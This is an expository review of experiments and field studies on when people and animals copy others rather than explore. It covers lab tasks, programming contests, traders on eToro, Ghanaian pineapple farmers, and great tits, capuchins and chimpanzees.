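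In the third season, the best design changed three times. Theory usually predicts less copying in a changing environment, but everyone except the mainland Chinese students copied more than before. Unlike in most models, a copier in this game took the design that the source had used on the same hunt, under the same conditions. A source could be slow to adjust to a change, but copying added no further delay. After each change, what the students had found out for themselves also no longer applied, which may have made copying more attractive.

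*The Choices of Others* (Bigoni, Boldrini and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with a clearer standard for how much people should copy. Participants looked for the better of two options. They could inspect one for free and then pay to inspect the other. Before starting, some saw which option a peer had finally chosen in the same search, but not whether the peer had inspected both. These participants should always have inspected the peer's choice first, because it was the better option if the peer had inspected both, and no worse on average than the other if the peer had inspected only one.

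Participants started with the peer's choice only about 70% of the time, even though the first inspection was free whichever option they chose. Failing to start there was their most expensive mistake. They did somewhat better at deciding whether to continue, which takes a subtler inference. If the peer's choice is very poor, the other option isn't worth inspecting, because the peer must have looked at both and found the other no better. Participants who had started with the peer's choice paid for the second inspection in 72% of cases where it was worthwhile and 20% of cases where it was not.

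### Copying too soon

People can also err in the other direction. In *Social information can undermine individual performance in exploration-exploitation tasks*, Yahosseini, Reijula and colleagues (2018) had 322 people play farmers for 30 rounds. In each round they could plant a new crop with an unknown yield, replant their own best crop so far, or plant the best crop that one earlier participant had found. Yields ranged from 1 to 100 and averaged about 20. The researchers set the yield of the earlier participant's crop between 16 and 56, depending on the condition, and gave a control group no crop to copy.

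The control group averaged about 40 points per round. People who could copy a crop worth between 21 and 31 points earned less than that, and only those who could copy one worth 46 or 56 earned more. Most people planted the other person's crop in the first few rounds whatever its value, which delayed finding a better one. They could have waited, because the crop was available to them at any time.

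A short calculation shows that whether exploring is worthwhile depends heavily on the value of the copied crop. Someone who knows how yields are distributed and gives up a crop worth 26 to try a new one loses about 6 points on average in that round. But the chance of finding a better crop is worth about 5 points in each later round, so exploring is worthwhile until almost the end of the game. Giving up a crop worth 56 loses about 36 points and gains only about 1 point per later round, which is too little even in the first round. The break-even value in the first round is about 54.

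Participants hardly adjusted how much they explored. They tried new crops in 7.8 rounds on average when the other person's crop was worth 16, and in 7.5 rounds when it was worth 56. They knew that most crops yielded little, but not the exact distribution.

Participants' early copying was more reasonable than it looks. The average best crop in the control group was worth 56.2, just above the break-even value, and participants had no reason to think the crop they saw was worse than usual. But the researchers had picked seven values that averaged only 33, so the loss from copying too soon depended partly on which sources they showed.

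Across these experiments, people adjusted too little for how good the source was. They passed up good arrowhead designs they could have copied, and they copied mediocre crop choices. The form of the task probably mattered too, because participants in the farming task could compare two yields at a glance, while those in the hunting task gave up a turn at designing when they copied.

### Do people think copied information is riskier?

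People might copy too little because they trust information from others less than their own. Cruz y Celis Peniche tested this idea in a preregistered online experiment with 240 British adults. Each participant first saw ten results for each of two crops with variable yields. One group planted the crops themselves. A second group chose which of two other players to watch, and a third did the same but also saw a sign of each player's wealth, ranging from a basket to an industrial harvester. Participants then picked the crop they thought was better and, over 20 rounds, chose between it and various crops with a known, certain yield.

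Everyone saw the same yields. People who had learned from others showed no clear tendency to choose the certain crop more often than those who had explored. Such a tendency would be expected if people considered copied information riskier. The odds of choosing the uncertain crop were 5% lower for people who had watched others without seeing signs of wealth than for those who had explored, and 27% higher for people who had also seen the signs.

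The result doesn't rule out distrust. The 95% interval for the first of these comparisons runs from 39% lower to 51% higher, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The test also relies on people avoiding crops they feel unsure about, but participants who said they were more certain took no more risks than the others. And because the experiment assigned people to a way of learning, it measured how they used copied information, not how willing they were to copy.

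Cruz y Celis Peniche suggests that exploring may be more fun than copying. In earlier experiments, people who copied missed out on part of the game, whereas in this one everybody had a similar task. This explanation would fit the arrowhead results, but it still needs testing because this experiment did not vary how enjoyable copying was.

### A consistent source or a noisy one?

Morishita, Murawski and colleagues (2025), in *Whom do we prefer to learn from in observational reinforcement learning?*, let people choose between an exploratory source, which reveals more, and a steadier one, which is better to imitate. They expected people to prefer the more exploratory source and so benefit from its exploration without taking the losses themselves. After a pilot with 20 people, they preregistered a main experiment with 55.

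The task was a bandit problem with three options that paid out with probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Participants first watched two sources play 30 rounds each. Both learned in the same way, but one nearly always took the option that looked best to it, while the other often chose at random. Participants then picked one of the two to accompany them through 60 rounds with new pictures, so they had to learn again which option was best. In each round, they saw what the source chose and whether it won, and then made their own choice. They never saw their own results, so everything they learned came from the source. (The sources were computer programs, although participants believed they were earlier players.)

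In the main experiment, participants chose the consistent source about 70% of the time. In the pilot, 13 of the 20 participants mostly chose the consistent source, five mostly chose the noisy one, and two chose both equally often.

The consistent source was also more successful and more predictable, so this does not show that people dislike exploratory sources. Once it knew the true probabilities, the consistent source would pick the best option 99% of the time and win about 75% of rounds. The noisy one would pick it only 46% of the time and win 56% of rounds, not much better than the 50% it would win by choosing at random. The noisy source also explored inefficiently, because it kept trying options whose value it already knew.

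Morishita and colleagues tried to separate these influences statistically, using differences in how the sources happened to perform. A source's winnings predicted people's choices best. The next best predictor, about half as strong, was how well a model of the participant's own learning could predict the source's moves. How much the source revealed about the options had no reliable effect. This analysis was exploratory, and the three measures varied together. A better test would use sources that win equally often but differ in how much they explore.

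Preferring the consistent source may also have been sensible. The task had only three options and their payoffs never changed, so a little exploration was enough. The researchers suggest swapping the payoffs partway through, which would make an exploratory source more useful.

People who preferred the consistent source also relied more on imitating its actions, while those who preferred the noisy one relied relatively more on its wins and losses. This pattern agrees with the theory, but the experiment does not establish whether people's preference for a source caused their way of learning or the reverse. People who like to imitate may choose consistent sources, or a consistent source may encourage imitation. The 52 people in the pilot and main experiment who chose each kind of source at least once imitated the consistent source more than the noisy one, which supports the second explanation,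 at least in part.

Choosing a source also seems to make people more willing to follow it. When Bigoni and colleagues let participants choose which of four peers to observe, the share who started with the peer's option rose from about 70% to over 80%, though the evidence for this increase is weak. When participants saw ratings of the peers' past performance but could not choose the peer, the share fell to between 50% and 60%. Poor ratings apparently put them off, even though a poorly rated peer's choice should still have been the better place to start.

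### Are copying rules learned?

Much of the evolutionary literature treats "copy the majority" and "copy the successful" as specialised rules that do not depend on experience. Schultner and colleagues argue that people learn such rules from reward, the same way they learn which foods taste good.

In their model, every option has features, such as its colour, the share of other people choosing it or how much those people earn. The learner gives each feature a weight, and an option's expected value Q is the sum of its features multiplied by their weights. After the learner chooses an option and receives a reward R, each weight w changes by

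α(R − Q)x,

where x is the value of that feature for the chosen option and α is the learning rate. Suppose all weights start at zero and α is 0.1. If the learner takes an option that 80% of others chose and receives a reward of 1, the weight on others' choices rises to 0.08. The learner will then be slightly more inclined to follow the majority in other situations too, including ones with completely new options.

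The weights also determine which option a learner prefers when copying rules conflict. Suppose 80% of people use option A and earn 0.2 on average, while the other 20% use option B and earn 0.8. If these are the only features that matter, the learner prefers A when the weight on others' choices is greater than the weight on their payoffs, and B when it is smaller.

Schultner and colleagues tested the model in six online experiments with 1,941 people. In the first, 285 people chose 50 times between two colours, one of which paid out 80% of the time and the other 20%. They could see what 100 other players had supposedly chosen. Half of the participants saw a majority that usually chose the better colour, and the rest saw one that usually chose the worse. Everyone then chose between two new, equally good colours. On the first such choice, 92% of those who had seen a reliable majority followed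 the majority, compared with 30% of those who had seen an unreliable one.

The same pattern appeared in a second experiment, where people saw others' average payoffs instead of their choices. In a third, people saw both, but only one predicted rewards, and they later tended to follow that one when the two conflicted. The effect carried over to a different task, in which people estimated how many items were on a screen and could revise their answer after seeing somebody else's. Those who had learned to trust the majority typically moved 36% of the way towards the other person's estimate, compared with 27% for those who had learned to distrust it.

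The sixth experiment tested whether people learn about colours and about other people through the same mechanism. If they do, they should divide the credit for a win between the two, so somebody who wins after choosing a blue square that most others also chose should learn less about blue than somebody who sees only the square. When participants later chose between equally good colours, they preferred the ones they had learned about without seeing other people's choices. Between equally bad colours, they preferred the ones they had learned about while seeing others' choices, as the model predicts. But divided attention might produce the same pattern, since people watching a crowd may pay less attention to colours.

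These experiments are strong evidence that people can learn when to copy and whom, but weaker evidence against specialised rules. The main alternative in the statistical comparison was a rule that could not change with experience, which was bound to do badly in experiments designed to change people's behaviour. Comparing learning with an evolved rule that adjusts to conditions would be a harder test. People also seem to have started with a bias towards the majority, and the best-fitting version of the model includes one. Schultner and colleagues accept that this bias could be inborn. To find out, researchers would have to follow how children's copying develops alongside the rewards it brings them.

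Differences between societies also suggest that experience matters. In the first season of the arrowhead game, mainland Chinese students had about twice the odds of copying on a given hunt that British students had. Students in Hong Kong, and Chinese students who had come to Britain within the previous two years or so, copied about as much as the British. Mesoudi and colleagues attribute this to contact with Western culture. But the Chinese students in Britain came almost entirely from Shanghai, Beijing and Guangzhou, while the mainland group was studying in a much smaller city. Growing up in a big city, or being the kind of person who goes abroad to study, might explain the difference equally well. Students' answers to a questionnaire about individualism and collectivism did not help predict how much they copied.

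### Following the majority when most people are too cautious

People who learn by trial and error often become too wary of risky options. Suppose a safe option always pays 1, while a risky one pays 1.5 on average but varies widely. Someone who has bad luck with the risky option stops using it and never discovers that it is better, whereas someone who has good luck keeps using it and soon learns its true value. People therefore correct overestimates of the risky option sooner than underestimates. Researchers call this the *hot stove effect*.

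*Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias* (Toyokawa and Gaissmaier, 2022) shows that conformity can reduce the bias toward the safe option, even though most people end up choosing that option. In the model, an individual's choice is a weighted average of what they would do alone and what the group is doing.

For example, an individual might choose the safe option 95% of the time on its own and give the group a weight of 30%. If seven out of ten group members use the safe option, the group's effect depends on how strongly the individual favours the majority.

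| Response to the group | Group's pull towards the safe option | Chance of trying the risky option |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the group | none | 5.0% |
| Copies in proportion to numbers | 70% | 12.5% |
| Mild conformity | 84% | 8.2% |
| Strong conformity | 97% | 4.5% |

The majority prefers the safe option, but less strongly than the disappointed individual does, so copying makes the individual more likely to try the risky option again. Some of those who return have good luck and stay. This weakens the majority for the safe option, which brings more people back. Once most of the group uses the risky option, conformity keeps them there. Strong conformity can prevent this process from starting, because it exaggerates the majority's preference for the safe option beyond the individual's own. If conformists also give the group a lot of weight, the group can stay stuck with whichever option was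 popular at the start.

In the experiment, 185 people played alone and 400 played in groups of two to eight. Taking risks was better on average in three of the four tasks and worse in the fourth. Within groups, people who gave more weight to others' choices took more risks in all four tasks, so they made better choices in three tasks and worse ones in the fourth. Simulations with values estimated from the participants suggest that the increase in risk-taking was smaller in the fourth task. Toyokawa and Gaissmaier argue that the harm may rarely matter outside the laboratory, because riskier options often pay more.

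The evidence for the correction is indirect. The researchers did not vary how much people copied, but estimated the weight people gave to others from the same choices that this weight then helped to explain. Most groups did not switch to the risky option, although this was possible in the model. One reason may be that many participants learned slowly from each result, which left only a mild hot stove effect to correct. Another may be that they gave others' choices a weight of only about 8% to 12%, too little for a majority to keep drawing in more people. The payoffs also stayed the same, which may have given people less reason to watch others once they had enough experience of their own. Toyokawa and Gaissmaier therefore propose repeating the experiment with a restless bandit, where they expect people to learn faster and rely more on each other.

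## Copying outside the laboratory: programmers, traders, farmers and animals

In most of the experiments with people, a bad choice cost a few coins, and the researchers decided whom participants could see. Outside the laboratory, exploring can take days of work or lose someone their savings or the income from a field. People and animals also find for themselves whom to copy. Researchers then have to work out who copied whom, because individuals in the same conditions may make the same choice without copying.

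### Programming contests

From 1998 to 2012 the software company MathWorks ran week-long online contests in which participants wrote programs for hard computing problems. Nobody could find an exact solution in the time available, so there was always room for improvement. Once the organisers had scored an entry, everyone could normally see its code, score and author's username, and build on it. The prizes were small, such as a T-shirt, and participants competed mainly for reputation. Exploring a new approach took time and work, and the approach usually failed.

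Miu, Gulley and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests*, analysed 47,967 entries to 19 contests. At least half the lines were new in only 3.8% of entries. The researchers measured the similarity of two entries by dividing twice the number of lines they shared by their combined length, so two 100-line programs with 90 lines in common score 0.9. Half of all entries scored above 0.9 when compared with the leading entry at the time. Only 26% were that similar to entries submitted after the leader, which suggests that people were copying the best code rather than just the latest.

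Entries from the same contest were probably similar because programmers copied each other, rather than because they were working on the same problem. These entries had 200 lines in common on average, compared with 8 for entries from different contests. In 13 of the contests, participants could not see each other's code for the first two days, and entries from that period mostly had little in common even though everybody was working on the same problem.

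Miu and colleagues distinguish *tweaks*, which keep most of the leader's code, from *leaps*, which depart from it. Tweaks outnumbered leaps by two or three to one among all entries, and by 16 to one among the roughly 6% that took the lead. A tweak was therefore five to eight times as likely as a leap to take the lead. But successful leaps improved the score about 11 times as much on average as successful tweaks. Unsuccessful leaps also fell much further short of the leader than unsuccessful tweaks.

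Multiplying the chance of success by the average gain suggests that a leap added 1.4 to 2 times as much to a contest's best score as a tweak did. This estimate is rough because the gains varied enormously, a leap probably took longer to write, and leaps may have been more common early on, when the leader was easier to beat. Still, it suggests that what was good for a participant conflicted with what was good for the group. A failed leap took up its author's time but left the leading program intact, and a successful one gave everybody something new to tweak. Participants who just wanted to take the lead therefore had good reason to leave the leaps to others, as in theories of free-riding.

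*Flexible learning, rather than inveterate innovation or copying, drives cumulative knowledge gain* (Miu, Gulley and colleagues, 2020), a second analysis of the contests, compared participants instead of entries. Participants who always or never stayed close to the leading code rarely took the lead. The most successful participants usually stayed fairly close to it but sometimes tried something very different.

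Some of this may reflect effort. Participants who took the lead at least once submitted ten times as many entries on average as the others. People who submit more entries tend to show a wider range of similarities and have more chances to lead. The main statistical model does not include the number of entries. A second model, which predicts participants' average scores, gives a result in the same direction and is somewhat less vulnerable to this problem.

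Reputation seems to have mattered too. When earlier entries had the same score, later ones more closely resembled those by people who had once taken the lead, even if only in a different contest. However, two entries can also resemble each other because both copied a third, and Miu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot distinguish this from direct copying.

### Whom traders follow

Users of the trading platform eToro, who trade mainly in foreign currencies, can set aside money to mirror another user's trades automatically. The platform records whom they follow, so researchers don't have to infer copying from similar trades. In *Bayesian collective learning emerges from heuristic social learning*, Krafft, Shmueli and colleagues (2021) analysed a year of these decisions, when the platform had 57,455 active users. The records do not show why a user chose a particular trader, so the researchers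 tested a model of the choice.

In their model, which they call *social sampling*, a user first picks a trader to consider, with a probability proportional to the trader's number of followers. The user then looks at the trader's latest result and accepts with probability η if the trader made a profit that day, and with probability 1 − η otherwise. A user who rejects the trader starts again. The chance of choosing a trader is therefore proportional to

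followers × η after a profitable day, and followers × (1 − η) after any other day.

Suppose trader A has 90 followers and had a bad day, while trader B has 10 followers and made a profit. If η is 0.9, the two are equally attractive. If η is 0.51, only about 10% of users choose B, so popularity changes slowly.

The rule uses one day's result, but a large group that follows it can keep track of all past results. Suppose the best trader profits on a fraction η of days and every other trader on half of them. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating probabilities on evidence, multiplies the probability that a given trader is the best by η after a profitable day and by 1 − η after any other day, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Social sampling does the same to each trader's share of followers. If followers start out evenly spread and the population is infinitely large, each trader's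 share of followers always equals the probability that this trader is the best. Choosing each option with the probability that it is the best is called Thompson sampling, and it balances exploration and exploitation almost optimally when average payoffs do not change.

The data partly fit the rule. A profitable day brought more new followers to traders who already had many. A regression in which popularity and recent performance reinforce each other explained 37% of the variation in traders' shares of new followers, compared with 27% for one that added the two effects and less than 1% for one that used only returns over the previous 30 days. But popularity was a poor guide to the probability that a trader was among the best. The correlation between the two was 0.03 for all traders and 0.17 for those with at least one follower. It rose to 0.43 for the second group when the researchers took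 logarithms to reduce the influence of extreme values.

Krafft and colleagues claim a near-optimal balance between exploration and exploitation only for the theory, and call the balance they observed among eToro users "suboptimal". The value of η that best fitted users' decisions was 0.51. In simulations of social sampling with eToro's actual profits and losses, this value did not give the best returns, because the group learned too slowly.

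The platform's design could explain some of the pattern. Users could sort traders by popularity, which made those with many followers easier to find. The site also featured certain traders, though the data do not record this. Krafft and colleagues reply that users could just as easily have relied on performance figures, but traders could make those figures look better by leaving losing trades open. The analysis also gives old and recent results equal weight and does not account for changes in a trader's skill, so it cannot show whether followers were relying on outdated information.

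Social sampling also cannot discover a trader whom nobody follows. In the simulations, the researchers had to add a small constant to every trader's popularity so that such traders could gain followers. Like Schlag's improving rules, the model needs some exploration from outside.

### Farmers and a new crop

In southern Ghana in the 1990s, farmers who had long grown maize and cassava began to grow pineapples for export to Europe. Pineapples respond strongly to fertiliser, and the farmers disagreed about how much to use. They could not test different amounts within one plot, because exporters harvested a whole plot on a single day and the fruit had to ripen together. Each trial therefore took up an entire plot, and the harvest came about seven months after the last fertiliser was applied.

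Conley and Udry (2008), in *Learning About a New Technology* (journal version 2010), used a two-year survey of 180 households in three villages to test whether these farmers learned from each other. They asked each respondent about seven randomly chosen people from the same village, including whether the respondent had ever gone to them for farming advice. They counted two farmers as contacts if either had gone to the other for advice, and a harvest as good news if it earned more than was typical for nearby plots with similar fertiliser use at about the same time.

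If a contact had done unexpectedly well with more or less fertiliser than a farmer had last used, the farmer tended to adjust in that direction on the next planting. A one-standard-deviation increase in the researchers' measure of such news was associated with an extra 4 cedis' worth of fertiliser per plant, twice the average amount. Farmers were also more likely to change how much they used if contacts who used about the same amount had disappointing harvests.

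Novices responded to good news, while farmers who had grown pineapples for several years showed no clear response. This supports the explanation that novices were learning from others, because a shared cause such as rain should affect experienced farmers too. Farmers also responded more to news from experienced contacts than to news from novices, and more to news from contacts of similar wealth.

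Farmers who copied a successful contact were sometimes copying luck. Conley and Udry believe that most of the farmers used too little fertiliser. Their main evidence is that virtually all pineapple farmers in these villages were using some when they returned several years later. Yet the number of farmers who cut back after a contact had done well with little fertiliser was about the same as the number who used more after a contact had done well with a lot. Profits grew by an average of 62 cedis per plant for those who cut back and 122 for those who used more.

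The main results come from only 107 changes in fertiliser use by 47 farmers, who had chosen their own contacts. People who seek each other's advice may be alike in ways that also affect how they farm. To reduce this problem, Conley and Udry repeated the analysis with contacts predicted from characteristics such as clan, age and where people farmed, and novices still followed successes. Most of the fertiliser decisions also came after the survey had recorded who asked whom for advice, so farmers are unlikely to have picked contacts to match a decision already made.

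Conley and Udry describe a 1995 study by Foster and Rosenzweig in which farmers named friends and neighbours as an important source of information about fertiliser. Foster and Rosenzweig had no records of who talked to whom, so they had to treat the whole village as each farmer's source. Learning from others may matter less elsewhere. Conley and Udry also cite a randomised experiment in western Kenya in which Duflo, Kremer and Robinson gave some farmers information about the profitability of fertiliser, but neither neighbours' experience nor farmers' own had much influence on its use.

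Farmers may also wait for others to explore. *Social Networks and Technology Adoption in Northern Mozambique* (Bandiera and Rasul, 2006) found that farmers were more likely to adopt a new crop as the number of adopters among their family and friends rose, but only up to a point, after which more adopters made adoption less likely. The working-paper version suggests that farmers who know many adopters may delay to free-ride on what the others find out. Farmers who were better informed about the crop were less sensitive to others' choices, which makes sense if farmers use those choices as information.

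Adoption may also fall because farmers who know many adopters have seen enough to decide that the crop is a poor choice for their own land. Following the same farmers over several seasons would help to distinguish them from farmers who are waiting, because those who are waiting should adopt once the results are good.

### Birds, monkeys and chimpanzees

In animal experiments, researchers can change the payoffs. Great tits, small songbirds that feed in flocks in winter, can learn to open a puzzle box by pushing its door left or right, and electronic tags record which side each bird chose. *Immigrant birds learn from socially observed differences in payoffs* describes an earlier experiment by Aplin, Sheldon and McElreath, in which the rewards changed after birds had settled on one side. After two weeks, about half of the birds whose usual side now paid less had switched. The birds relied mostly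 on their own experience and still favoured common choices, but there was no evidence that payoffs affected their copying.

The newer experiment tested whether moving to a different place would change this. The researchers caught 144 wild great tits and kept them in aviaries in groups of eight, each with a tutor trained to prefer one side of the box. Once other birds had learned the tutor's solution, the researchers swapped two birds overnight between groups with opposite preferences. In some cases, the side the residents preferred now held mealworms, while the side the newcomers had preferred still held the less popular buffalo worms. In some cases, the foliage also changed, from pine to deciduous or the reverse.

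The table shows the estimated chance that a newcomer used the residents' side on the first day.

| | Same type of foliage | New type of foliage |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides equally good | 7% | 1% |
| Residents' side better | 50% | 90% |

According to the best-fitting learning model, newcomers in unfamiliar foliage switched quickly because they watched the residents and gave extra weight to better rewards. Those in familiar foliage switched more slowly, mainly through their own experience. But the two kinds of learning are hard to separate, because newcomers typically tried the residents' side after only two solutions. Once a bird has found a mealworm there, its own experience is enough to explain why it returns. The estimate of the extra weight on better rewards is also uncertain, since its 89% interval includes zero and only nine newcomers in unfamiliar foliage used the box.

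Van Leeuwen and Call (2016) avoided this problem in their study of captive chimpanzees, *Conservatism and “copy-if-better” in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)*, by ensuring that copying never brought a better reward. Each chimpanzee learned to exchange one of three types of token for a piece of carrot. It then watched a demonstrator exchange a second type, either for carrot or for a better reward, banana. The observer received only carrot whichever token it chose, so its own results gave it no reason to switch.

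The chimpanzees used their familiar token in about 60% of exchanges. When they used another, they preferred the demonstrator's token to the third type if it had brought the demonstrator a banana, but not if it had brought carrot. Neither curiosity nor a general tendency to copy would explain this difference. The experiment shows that chimpanzees can copy a better-rewarded source, but it gives little evidence of how often they would do so if copying improved their own rewards.

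Experiments also suggest that wild monkeys copy techniques that pay off. Barrett, McElreath and Perry (2017), in *Pay-off-biased social learning underlies the diffusion of novel extractive foraging traditions*, gave capuchins a new food and tracked how techniques for extracting it spread. Canteloup, Cera and colleagues (2021), in *Processing of novel food reveals payoff and rank-biased social learning*, ran a similar experiment with vervet monkeys and found that the rank of the monkey being copied also mattered. An efficient technique can also spread because individuals try it and keep using it, so researchers have to separate copying from trial and error statistically.

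### Copying or a shared environment?

In Conley and Udry's data, shared conditions can easily look like copying. As a check, they repeated their analysis for maize and cassava, this time looking at how much labour farmers used. People in these villages had grown the two crops together for decades and had little left to learn about them. As Conley and Udry had expected, farmers did not respond to their contacts' successes.

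But when the researchers replaced each farmer's advice contacts with the farmers on nearby plots, farmers did seem to copy. A one-standard-deviation increase in the measure of nearby successes went with an extra 153,000 cedis' worth of labour per hectare, about a third of the average. Conley and Udry attribute this entirely to shared growing conditions, such as soil moisture, weeds and pests. A researcher who knew where the plots were but not who asked whom for advice could have mistaken it for social learning.

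One way around the problem is to give individuals equally good options. *Siblings and nonparental adults provide alternative pathways to cultural inheritance* studied wild great tit families using puzzle boxes that gave access to mealworms on either side. Some parents were restricted to one side, so a young bird's choice of side could help show whom it had learned from. Young birds learned from siblings and other adults as well as from their parents. Equal payoffs make copying easier to detect, but such an experiment can't show whether birds choose to learn from those who lead them to better options.

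Field data can capture events that are too rare for most experiments. In the programming contests, only about one in several hundred entries was a leap that took the lead, but these leaps brought the largest improvements. However, none of the studies of programmers, traders and farmers varied the exploration cost while keeping everything else the same. People with lower exploration costs may also have had more skill, money or land, so these studies do not directly show how much more people copy when the exploration cost rises.
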